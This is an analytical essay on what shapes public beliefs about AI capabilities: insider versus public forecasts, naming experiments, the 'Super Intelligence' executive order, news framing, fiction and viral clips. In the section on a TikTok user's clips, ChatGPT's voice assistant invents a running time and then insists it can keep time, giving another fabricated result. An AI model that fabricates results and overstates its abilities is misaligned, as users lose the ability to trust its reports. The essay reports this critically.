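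The study used a fictional chatbot called Waso so that opinions of ChatGPT would not influence the answers. This was sensible for studying awareness, but Waso has no actual error rate, so estimates of how often it fails cannot be right or wrong.

Li and colleagues also describe an earlier study of ChatGPT in which people who knew more about the product saw greater risks in it, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. It would therefore be wrong to treat having used AI as a stand-in for knowing about it, as casual discussion of these polls often does.

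### People who build AI

If exposure to AI makes people's beliefs about it more accurate, the difference should be easiest to see among people who work at AI companies. In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues, working for Anthropic, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. They asked when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, ranging from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents were told to ignore whether any company would use AI for the job. The question therefore measures both what people believe AI can do now and what they expect it to do later.

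The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, according to a Korean developer forum's detailed account of the study, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). They disagreed about AI's future, which produced the gap between 39 and 91 percent on a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

On these eight tasks, insiders were about as accurate as the public in judging what AI can already do, provided that both groups had the same system in mind. Similar percentages of each group said that AI could do each task, so similar percentages were wrong, whether or not it could. For example, if 60 percent of each group says that AI can do a task, then 40 percent of each group is wrong if it can, and 60 percent is wrong if it can't.

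That proviso is a weakness, because Anthropic employees use the strongest models every day and may see some before release, while a member of the public may be thinking of a free assistant. The question about a skilled professional is also coarse, since two people can agree that AI writes emails as well as a professional but disagree widely about how often it writes a bad one.

The samples differ in ways that matter for the forecasts:

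| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11 to 23 August | 9 to 12 August |
| Source | Morning Consult's online panel, which people choose to join | Internal poll covering all departments |
| Weighting | To match the adult population | None |
| "Don't know" | Offered | Not offered, but staff could skip questions |
| Date asked about | 2027 for half, 2030 for half | 2030 for all |

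Between 12 and 21 percent of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those people out of the percentages. The 39 percent is therefore a share of those with an opinion, and equals between 31 and 34 percent of everyone who answered the question. PyTorchKR also notes that the panel misses adults who don't use the internet, and that weighting by age, income and education may not remove every difference between people who join panels and people who don't.

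Public expectations also changed. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent, the largest change on any item. OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem the same month, which may have contributed to the rise, though nobody tested this.

Anthropic sells AI, and its staff would profit if the expectations came true. The company says their answers are not its official forecast, and it chose them because they build and use frontier AI every day. They could be better forecasters because they see how quickly internal models improve. They could also be worse, because people who expect AI to progress slowly have less reason to work at Anthropic, and staff spend their days with colleagues who agree with them.

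Specialists without a stake in an AI company lean the same way to some extent. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports on a study led by Philipp Brauner of RWTH Aachen University. In early 2023, his team showed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts a selection from 71 scenarios for the coming decade, such as AI tutoring students or destroying humanity. On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. But they considered the apocalyptic scenarios highly unlikely and improvements in healthcare highly probable, whereas the public thought a loss of control to machines was likely.

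The experts' judgements also varied much more across the 71 scenarios, while the public rated nearly all of them close to a general level of concern. Good calibration requires such variation, but a person can rate the scenarios very differently and still be wrong about most of them. Much of the experts' variation was also in how good or bad they thought each outcome would be, which is an attitude rather than a judgement about what AI can do.

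In Todd's comparison, insiders' forecasts for the past two years were more accurate than the public's. Although mathematics has no Nobel Prize, the staff's 91 percent looks much less extravagant since November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis than it might have in August.

Even if insiders are right about what AI will be able to do, they could be wrong about how it will affect the economy. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model and calculated the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4 percent a year for the public and 17.1 percent for staff. Before these results came out, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas had dismissed predictions of double-digit growth. They pointed out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6 percent a year, and that growth at that rate would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. *Anthropic's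 new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes Moll's theory that AI insiders extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry to the whole economy. Moll thinks industry insiders made the same mistake during Germany's gas crisis in 2022.

Anthropic's own data fit this theory quite well. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed more than anything else to the gap in implied growth. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26 percent said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic's staff. Both groups may be describing their own work correctly. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies still hadn't built a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers. If that is right, an AI company employee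 can be accurate about how much AI helps with software and badly wrong to assume it helps an accountant or a nurse as much. Moll's objection is much weaker against the 91 percent, since a single discovery would prove the staff right even if the rest of the economy didn't change.

### Who becomes a user

Even a large gap in accuracy between users and non-users would not show that using AI makes people more accurate. People choose whether to use it, and those who do may have already differed from those who don't. A gap that arises this way is called a selection effect.

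AI users may score higher than non-users on tests of AI knowledge because they are better educated. Rutgers RAD Collaboratory's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* reports that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to use AI, trust it and know more about it. The findings come from the first round of the National AI Opinion Monitor, in autumn 2024. Suppose 300 graduates average 60 percent on a test, 700 other people average 45 percent, and using AI teaches nobody anything. If 60 percent of the graduates and 20 percent of the others use AI daily, the daily users will average about 53 percent and everyone else about 48 percent. The gap, nearly six points before rounding, comes entirely from education. Differences in age or interest in new gadgets could produce the same result.

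Selection of this kind should have favoured the daily users in the 2026 test, which makes their lead of about a point look even smaller. The advantage may have faded as AI spread beyond the well educated, since the share of adults who had tried a major tool rose from 50 to 72 percent between the two surveys. Or the 12 statements may have covered things that neither education nor AI use helps people judge much better.

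Attitudes are even more prone to selection bias, since people who like AI take it up and people who distrust it avoid it. The heavy users in the Morning Consult poll may have trusted AI companies before they started using chatbots. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, said that "use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". She may be right, but the survey compared different people at one time, and confident people may be quicker to adopt AI.

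Recruiting people online adds another selection effect. Anthropic commissioned its Public Record survey partly to reach non-users, whom a company can't learn about by asking its customers. But the Public Record, the Rutgers survey and the Morning Consult polls all took place online, so they miss the non-users who probably know least about AI, which would make the gap between users and non-users look smaller than it is.

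In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 31 percent of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. They still chose their jobs, so some selection effect remains, but it should be weaker than among people who took up AI out of curiosity. Comparing their scores with those of people in similar jobs that don't require AI would be a fairer test of whether users judge AI more accurately.

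## Does the name of a system change what people think it can do?

Experiments suggest that a system's name can change people's general impression of it and how much they trust it, but they give little evidence that the name changes what people think the system can do on a particular task. In September 2026 the US government began calling AI "Super Intelligence", and no experiment appears to have measured how the new name affects people's beliefs.

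### How a name could work

People can infer from a name what kind of thing a system is, and then assume it can do what things of that kind usually do. Tesla, for example, used the name "Autopilot" for a feature that steers a car and keeps its distance from traffic while the driver supervises. Someone who thinks an airliner's autopilot flies the plane alone may expect the car to drive itself. An airline pilot, who knows that the crew has to watch an autopilot, would expect much less.

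If names work this way, they should matter most to people who know nothing else about the system, and less once a question or demonstration supplies details. A name can also change which system a person has in mind. "Robot" may make someone picture a factory arm, and "AI" a chatbot.

### Ten names for decision software

The most direct test is *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022). It studied the names for software that makes decisions or helps people make them, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The team picked ten names that researchers had used when describing such software to participants: algorithm, artificial intelligence, automated system, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, robot, sophisticated statistical model and technical system.

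The first experiment had 397 participants, mostly British, after the team removed people who failed attention checks. Each saw one randomly chosen name, with no description of the system behind it, so about 40 people saw each name. They rated how much they agreed with statements about the system, and the team combined these ratings into scores for six properties.

| Property | Variation in ratings explained by the name (%) |
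|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44 |
| Tangibility (having a clear shape in mind) | 36 |
| Competence | 18 |
| Controllability | 14 |
| Human-likeness | 14 |
| Complexity | 11 |

With ten groups of this size, chance alone would explain about 2 percent, so the name mattered for all six. Participants associated "artificial intelligence", "computer" and "computer program" with relatively high competence, and "decision support system" and "sophisticated statistical model" with especially low competence. They also thought artificial intelligence was more human-like than most of the others.

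Some of these differences just reflect participants using English correctly. A computer is easier to picture than an algorithm, and nobody told participants that the ten names could refer to the same software. The competence rating is also vague. One of its six statements was that the system "has great potential in terms of what it can be used for", which is closer to an expectation than a belief about what the system can do now.

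Langer and colleagues then asked the same people to rate the system on 13 specific tasks, including predicting the weather, reading X-rays and evaluating job interviews, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better than a human). This time the names made no significant difference. Compared with "artificial intelligence", average ratings ranged from 0.14 points lower for "decision support system" to 0.04 points higher for "computer". The task made about ten times as much difference, with participants rating the systems 1.8 points higher at predicting the weather than at diagnosing mental illness.

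The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference between "artificial intelligence" and any other name could be as large as 0.4 points, a tenth of the scale. The analysis also looked only for names that raised or lowered ratings across all 13 tasks, so it could have missed opposite effects on different tasks. For example, if "robot" made people more optimistic about driving and more pessimistic about therapy, the two changes would have cancelled out.

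Langer and colleagues suggest another reason for the result. When people are asked to compare a system with a human, they may treat every name as meaning "not a human". Names might matter more if people were asked only how well the system does the task. Most of the polls on AI's abilities also ask for a comparison with humans, so the choice between "AI" and "an AI tool" probably had little influence on their results. Americans rated AI much lower at "scientific research" than at "research", so the wording of the task seems to matter much more.

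### A more impressive name can earn less trust

In a second experiment, with 622 participants, Langer and colleagues measured trust and fairness. Each person read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system decides which machine part Chris should check in a factory. In the other, it judges Chris's performance from recordings of customer-service calls. Within each version, the wording differed only in whether the decision came from an algorithm, an automated system, artificial intelligence, a computer program, a robot, a sophisticated statistical model or a human manager.

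In the second experiment, participants trusted a system more when it was called an algorithm, a robot or a statistical model than when it was called artificial intelligence. They also thought it fairer when it was called an algorithm or a statistical model. In the first experiment, people considered a system called an algorithm less competent than one called artificial intelligence. The two experiments used different people, but together they suggest that a name can both raise people's opinion of a system's ability and lower their trust in it.

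The effect on trust also depended on the job. Of all the names, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for judging Chris's performance and the worst for assigning Chris's work. The names made no difference on a set of seven questions about whether the procedure was just. Langer and colleagues think a name may raise the answer to one question and lower the answer to another, so the effects cancel out when the answers are averaged. Chance may also explain some of the differences on the single questions.

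The stories came from an earlier study by Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a robot or a computer program. With the other four names, participants trusted the system significantly less than the manager. Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of word could determine whether a study confirms an earlier one. That is a fair warning to researchers, but the name can't be the whole explanation here, because Lee's own word, "algorithm", was one of the four that failed to reproduce the result. Only about 45 people read each version, and with groups that small, one comparison can easily reach statistical significance while a very similar one misses it.

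### Human-like descriptions

Companies and journalists also describe AI in words normally used for people, such as "thinks", "decides" and "understands". Critics say this misleads the public about what AI can do. They object to "hallucination", for example, because the word may suggest that a model perceives things.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like descriptions of AI affect trust. They invented two AI systems and randomly gave 954 people either a human-like description or a plainer one. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the systems with human-like descriptions. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of product and type of human-like wording than on whether the wording was human-like at all.

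*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts and asked about more than trust. Between January and May 2026, participants in the United States read seven or eight pages of news and explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. The team edited each set of articles into a human-like version and a plain one. For instance, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the team compared how much their answers changed.

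The questions covered 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the data favoured the hypothesis that human-like wording made no difference. The evidence on whether AI will match teachers was inconclusive, though for the language-model articles alone there was weak evidence that the wording changed people's answers.

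To check that reading could change people's minds in a single sitting, the team had another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The 97 people in the final sample came away with a much worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the change in their view of society was overwhelming (a Bayes factor of about 147,000). But their answers about AI replacing human workers barely changed, and on that measure the data were seven times more likely if the articles had no effect. The check therefore shows that a text can quickly change attitudes to AI and confidence in testing, but not that it can quickly change beliefs about AI's ability. This makes the lack of an effect from human-like wording on those beliefs less informative than it looks.

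The team also excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so the final sample was made up of careful readers. A label may have more influence on someone who reads only a headline. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could build up over years of exposure.

The effect of wording matters especially in cars, where a driver who expects too much may stop watching the road. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy on labelling the AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable". As with the human-like wording, the labels made no overall difference to people's judgements, though the effect may vary with the product and the question. These labels are weaker than a name like "Autopilot", since "reliable" does not indicate whether the system can drive without supervision.

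### Do first impressions survive use?

In the experiments above, people judged systems they had never used. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) had participants talk to a chatbot. Everyone used the same one, but the team told some participants that it had caring motives, some that its motives were manipulative and the rest that it had none. People who perceived a caring motive rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

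This suggests that an impression formed beforehand can survive at least a little use. But the comparison is between people who perceived different motives, and not everyone believes what a researcher tells them. Someone who already likes chatbots may be more likely both to see a caring motive and to rate performance highly. Comparing the groups as the researchers randomly assigned them avoids this selection effect, so it better measures the effect of the descriptions.

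The higher ratings may also have been partly accurate. MIT News reported the team's view that a description of a chatbot changes how people behave towards it, which changes its replies. A user who expects a caring listener may write longer, more open messages and get more helpful answers. If so, the description has made the chatbot work better for that user, and their higher rating is accurate.

One session is a short test of how a name affects what people think a system can do. Experience can override a first impression, but mainly where users can tell a good answer from a bad one. A cook soon finds out whether a chatbot's recipe works, but a tenant who asks about a lease may never learn that the answer was wrong and may keep judging the chatbot by its name. Any effect of a name should therefore last longest among non-users and in subjects where users rarely find out how well the system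 did.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows (Wiley, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of the new term. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the adviser had 60 days to do so.

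The administration mainly argues that the new name is more accurate. According to the order, today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. On 4 December Trump called "super intelligence" a "much more accurate term" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He has also argued that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and according to a White House fact sheet, the old name implies that AI merely copies human thinking.

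The strongest part of this argument is that the name "artificial intelligence" now understates what AI can do in some fields. John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, long before any machine could prove a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove. In mathematics, "super" is now a reasonable description of the best systems.

However, the order applies the new name to far more than the best systems. For now it keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. A program that suggests films fits that definition. Evidence about frontier systems can't justify calling everything it covers super intelligent.

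The critics object that "superintelligence" already has a meaning. Giella notes that it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, and one company founder she interviewed defined it as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field. Even the best public models don't meet that definition, since they still make persistent mistakes on elementary questions about pictures. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said on 1 December that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, only for a frontier language model that had reached or come close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

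*Intelligence(s) rebranded* (Thorne, 2026) quotes a related objection from ChatGPT, which the linguist Tony Thorne had asked to choose between the two names. ChatGPT warned that the new name can make a prediction about the future sound like a description of the present, so people might mistake it for a fact about what AI can do now. The argument is sound, but it would take an experiment to find out whether people actually make this mistake.

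The same is true of the claim that "artificial" makes AI sound fake. The word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or real but made by people, as in artificial light. If most people took it to mean fake, they should think less of a system called "artificial intelligence" than of the same system under another name. But Langer and colleagues found that "artificial intelligence" was among the names people associated with the most competence. Their participants were mostly British and answered by early 2022 at the latest, and "super intelligence" was not one of the ten names. The study therefore doesn't settle what Americans think in 2026, but it is better evidence than anything the administration has offered.

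The label's main aim may be to improve attitudes toward AI rather than to change beliefs about its ability. In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026), Axios described the label as part of a wider effort by leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley, who worry that a public backlash will slow AI's development. The label could fail to improve attitudes even if it did make people think AI more capable. For example, someone worried about losing a job to AI would have no reason to find greater capability reassuring.

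The available figures do not yet show whether the name has affected people's beliefs about what AI can do. Lawler cites a YouGov poll from the week of the order in which 53 percent of respondents considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence", but a preference between names does not show what either leads people to expect. Trump's own online vote, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", offered only "superior intelligence" as an alternative. EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) reports that Americans in all 50 states searched Google more often for the old term, but that only shows which words they type.

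### A proper test of the new name

A proper test would randomly assign people to questions that differ only in the system's name. Some would read "artificial intelligence", some "super intelligence" and some a duller term such as "computer program". The pollster would ask each person to guess how often the best available system succeeds at tasks with known success rates, such as research-level maths problems and simple questions about pictures. If the question didn't specify the best available system, "super intelligence" could make some people think of a machine that does not exist yet, and their higher guesses would not be mistakes about today's AI.

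The tasks need to include some on which the public underrates AI and some on which it overrates AI. If the new name raised every guess by ten points, people's guesses about frontier mathematics would probably become more accurate, while their guesses about tasks AI does badly, such as trick questions about pictures, would become less accurate. A test that used only one of these kinds of task would show only the improvement or only the harm.

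A poll comparing two names would need a larger sample than most polls. If people's guesses typically vary by about 30 points around the average, 1,100 people split between the names would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about five points, but detecting three points would take roughly 3,100. Langer and colleagues found such small differences between names that 3,100 would be a sensible minimum.

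The test should also separate the effect of the name from people's opinions of the person promoting it. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, so Democrats and Republicans may react to "super intelligence" according to what they think of him. Half of each group could be told that the federal government uses the term, and the other half could see the term with no explanation. If the name raised estimates of what the system can do only among Republicans who had been told about the government's use, the cause would be politics rather than the word "super".

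To find out whether any effect lasts once people have used the system, the researchers could let half the participants try it on some of the tasks, see which answers were right, and then guess again. They would repeat the questions with everyone a few weeks later. They should ask about trust and worry separately.

Comparing places that use different names would be a poor way to measure the name's effect. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", but Californians differ from other Americans in politics and in how many of them work in technology, and they also read federal websites. Those websites don't use the new name consistently. Giella found that a State Department page on AI supply chains introduces the project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The companies that sell AI may also limit the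 name's reach. Representatives of some told Axios that they planned to use "SI" when dealing with the president and the federal government, and others did not expect it to catch on anywhere else.

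## How do news, fiction and viral clips shape beliefs about AI?

News stories, films and videos give people much more material for judging AI than a system's name does. Technology companies are a leading source for newspaper stories about AI, and videos of AI failing have received millions of likes. But researchers have rarely tested whether news, films or videos change what people think AI can do. The best experiments measured how people judge AI's dangers, and most of the effects were small.

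### Company voices in the news

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry, and the rest came from government, universities, charities and elsewhere. Reporters typically turned to industry insiders for expert opinion on what a technology could do, and tended to present outside experts as sceptics. The articles were also vague about the technology, using "chatbot" 180 times and the names of the methods behind chatbots fewer than 20 times.

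That finding comes from one newspaper over three months, but older British research found something similar. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60 percent of articles in a 2018 study were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. The institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* adds that a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff, and that 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problem.

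The journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, criticizes reporting that repeats an executive's claim without context, correction or challenge. Executives' claims about AI can be true, and insiders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than the public's. But companies have little reason to tell reporters about the tasks their models failed, so readers can end up with true stories that describe only the models' best results.

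### Tone and ability

Most large studies of AI news measure its tone, which is a poor guide to how capable the news makes AI seem. A story about pupils using ChatGPT to cheat is negative, but it also presents ChatGPT as good at writing essays. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) found many such stories in the Globe and Mail and The Economist, along with open surprise at how much the chatbot could do.

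Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used software to classify 293,729 articles that mainstream outlets around the world published between January 2022 and July 2025. Positive articles outnumbered the rest throughout, and fewer than 30 percent were negative. However, many positive headlines were about investment and prizes for start-ups, and many negative ones were about insolvencies and a shortage of investors, so an article's tone may reflect business news rather than how well the AI works.

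North American news about AI is more negative than coverage in China, India and the Middle East, but less negative than North American news on other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to label the tone of 12,924 English-language articles from January 2022 to September 2024 and extract each story's moral, such as "be cautious" or "progress comes from working together". About 33 percent of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions and about 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects. North American stories were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but this gap shrank to 5 points after accounting for tone. About two-thirds of the extra caution therefore goes along with a general habit of negative reporting, though the models' reading of a story's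 moral is open to dispute.

Readers may also learn more about AI's effects than about its abilities. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that coverage of generative AI in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal dealt most often with its impact on society and the economy. Someone could read dozens of articles about the future of office work without learning how often an AI system completes an office task. A more useful content analysis would count how many stories about an AI success or failure also give the system's success rate.

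### Films and television

Many people saw AI in fiction long before they could use it. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of the listed AI films, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey it cites, 58 percent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure doesn't show how much of the information came from fiction. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and people now have many more ways to learn about AI.

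Studies linking fiction to beliefs are mostly correlational. *Great Expectations?* asked people how often they watched films or series about robots, which of 16 titles they had seen and whether they remembered the robots as good or bad, then related the answers to what they expected of real social robots. *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, a study of chatbots that offer psychological support, asked people whether films, forums or news had shown them AI as a villain. Correlations like these can't establish that fiction shaped the beliefs, because someone who expects a lot from robots may seek out films about them, and someone who fears AI may remember AI villains better. The counselling study also asked about films together with forums and news, so it can't isolate the effect of fiction.

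The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought popular stories distract the public from what AI can currently do. They may be right, but this is their opinion of what other people believe. Cataloguing the stories doesn't help much either. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, analysed 115 fictional AI systems but chose them partly for their diversity, so the collection doesn't show what a typical viewer sees.

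If fiction does mislead people, it may do so by making AI look equally capable at every task. Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is brilliant at calculation and would never miscount the letters in a word. A viewer who pictures AI this way may assume that a system that proves theorems can also count letters, and may decide the proofs were a trick when it miscounts. Fiction could then lead people to overestimate AI at first and underestimate it later. Nobody seems to have tested this, and polls show little sign of the initial overestimate. Kind, understanding robots are common in films, yet in August 2025 only a quarter of Americans thought AI could match a professional therapist.

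### The voice assistant that couldn't keep time

Every day a TikTok user known as Husk asks ChatGPT's voice assistant to do something simple and posts the result. In the best-known clip he asks it to time him running a mile, and it makes up a time. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It'll Take Another Year* reports that an interviewer showed the clip to Altman, the head of OpenAI, in spring 2026. Altman called the failure "a known issue" and said it might take another year to fix. Husk then played Altman's answer to ChatGPT, which insisted that it could keep time. He asked it to time another mile and said almost at once that he had finished, and it gave his time as 7 minutes 42 seconds.

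Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026) reports that Husk's videos have more than 15 million likes on TikTok. On Instagram, his posts consistently get likes, comments and shares equal to more than 10 percent of his followers, while accounts of his size typically get less than 1 percent. One viewer wrote that whenever they start to believe AI will replace humans, "one of your videos pops up and I'm instantly returned to reality". Axios concludes that his audience takes a very narrow failure as proof that AI can't do anything useful. The comments are weak evidence for that, since people who already doubted AI may be the most likely to comment.

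Viewers also had little reason to know which system they were watching. On 10 April, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the voice assistant ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best. When asked, it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, about two years earlier. Willison thought this would surprise many people, because it feels like the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one.

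Willison was responding to Karpathy, who had written that the free voice assistant could fumble the simplest questions while OpenAI's most expensive coding model spent an hour reorganising an entire body of software. Karpathy gave two reasons for the gap. A computer can check automatically whether code passes its tests, so coding suits a training method that rewards correct results. Businesses also pay more for coding, so companies put more people to work on it.

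On 8 July, OpenAI replaced its voice model with one that handles the conversation itself and passes questions that need a web search or deeper reasoning to a frontier model (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), executives acknowledged that voice users' lack of access to the best models had been a limitation. More than 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features by then, so many of them had been getting a poor sample of what AI could do.

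The clips continued after the upgrade. The next day, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* described one in which Husk asked the new model how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen", and it said two instead of four. The old model's age therefore only partly explains what viewers had seen. One possible cause is that the new model passes only some questions to a more powerful system, and counting letters doesn't look like a task that needs it.

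Some viral clips show AI products other than ChatGPT. LADbible's *AI chatbot that looks just like a real woman has meltdown* (2026) covered an 80-second video from late November in which Emma, an avatar made by Nuance Labs, breaks down after being asked to say the letter A. Someone scrolling past is likely to remember only that "AI" failed, even though Emma's failure is no evidence about ChatGPT.

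### Why true stories can mislead

A headline about a proof and a clip of a blunder can both be accurate and still give people a false idea of AI, because somebody picked each of them from a large number of attempts. Suppose one AI system fails 20 percent of simple questions and another fails 1 percent. If we ask each a single random question, the worse system is 20 times as likely to fail, so a failure is strong evidence that we have the worse one. But someone making a clip can keep asking. Over 300 different questions, the worse system is virtually certain to fail at least once, and the better system has a 95 percent chance of doing so. A clip of one failure is therefore almost no evidence of which system we are watching.

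The same arithmetic applies to success. A system that solves 1 percent of open mathematical problems has a 95 percent chance of solving at least one in 300 attempts, and the headline would look the same as one about a system that solves 20 percent. GPT-6 Astra failed to solve 63 of the 68 problems when it was tested on Epoch AI's open Erdős problems, but the headline "AI solves problem that defeated mathematicians" would still have been true.

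A rare success can still matter more than a rare failure. Once a proof is found, mathematicians can use it forever, so a system that succeeds once in 300 attempts may be extremely valuable, whereas a timer that works that rarely is useless. People who ask whether AI can advance mathematics should therefore give the headline considerable weight, while people deciding whether to rely on AI at work need to know how often it fails.

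Some of the failures in the clips are common. The old voice assistant couldn't keep time, so the video of the mile run accurately showed what any user would get. Viewers were wrong only if they generalized from it to other tasks or other AI systems.

### What the experiments measured

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI news, with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned either to read five headlines with their opening lines on one of three topics (catastrophic risks from AI, harms it already causes, or its benefits) or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style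 of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present-day harms such as bias and misinformation. The table shows how headlines about catastrophe changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
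| AI's capability to cause present-day harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present-day harm within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present-day harm if it happens | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a change that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and a dash marks a rating the study didn't report. Only the −0.42 supports the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. In every group of the third study, people rated AI as more capable of causing present-day harms than catastrophes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, acknowledges that this counts against the idea that catastrophic stories distract individuals, but notes that such stories could still divert funding or regulators' attention.

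The result in the first row is the closest to evidence that news changes beliefs about what AI can do, and the effect is modest. A rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7 percent of the scale's range. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which mixes what AI can do now with what may happen later. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that their first measure might combine different judgements and separated them in the later studies. No wording of the question could have shown whether the headlines made people more accurate, because nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe.

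Other experiments also provide little evidence on whether media change beliefs about what AI can do. In Hou and colleagues' study, articles about catastrophic risks changed readers' attitudes, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed readers' beliefs about AI matching doctors. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about personal harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health, raised concern about AI. It didn't measure beliefs about AI's abilities.

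No published experiment appears to have shown people enthusiastic or sceptical coverage of AI and then asked them to guess how often a named system succeeds at particular tasks. Hoes and Gilardi's study comes closest to testing enthusiastic coverage this way, because it included positive headlines, but its analysis concentrates on the catastrophic ones.

### Hype or dismissal?

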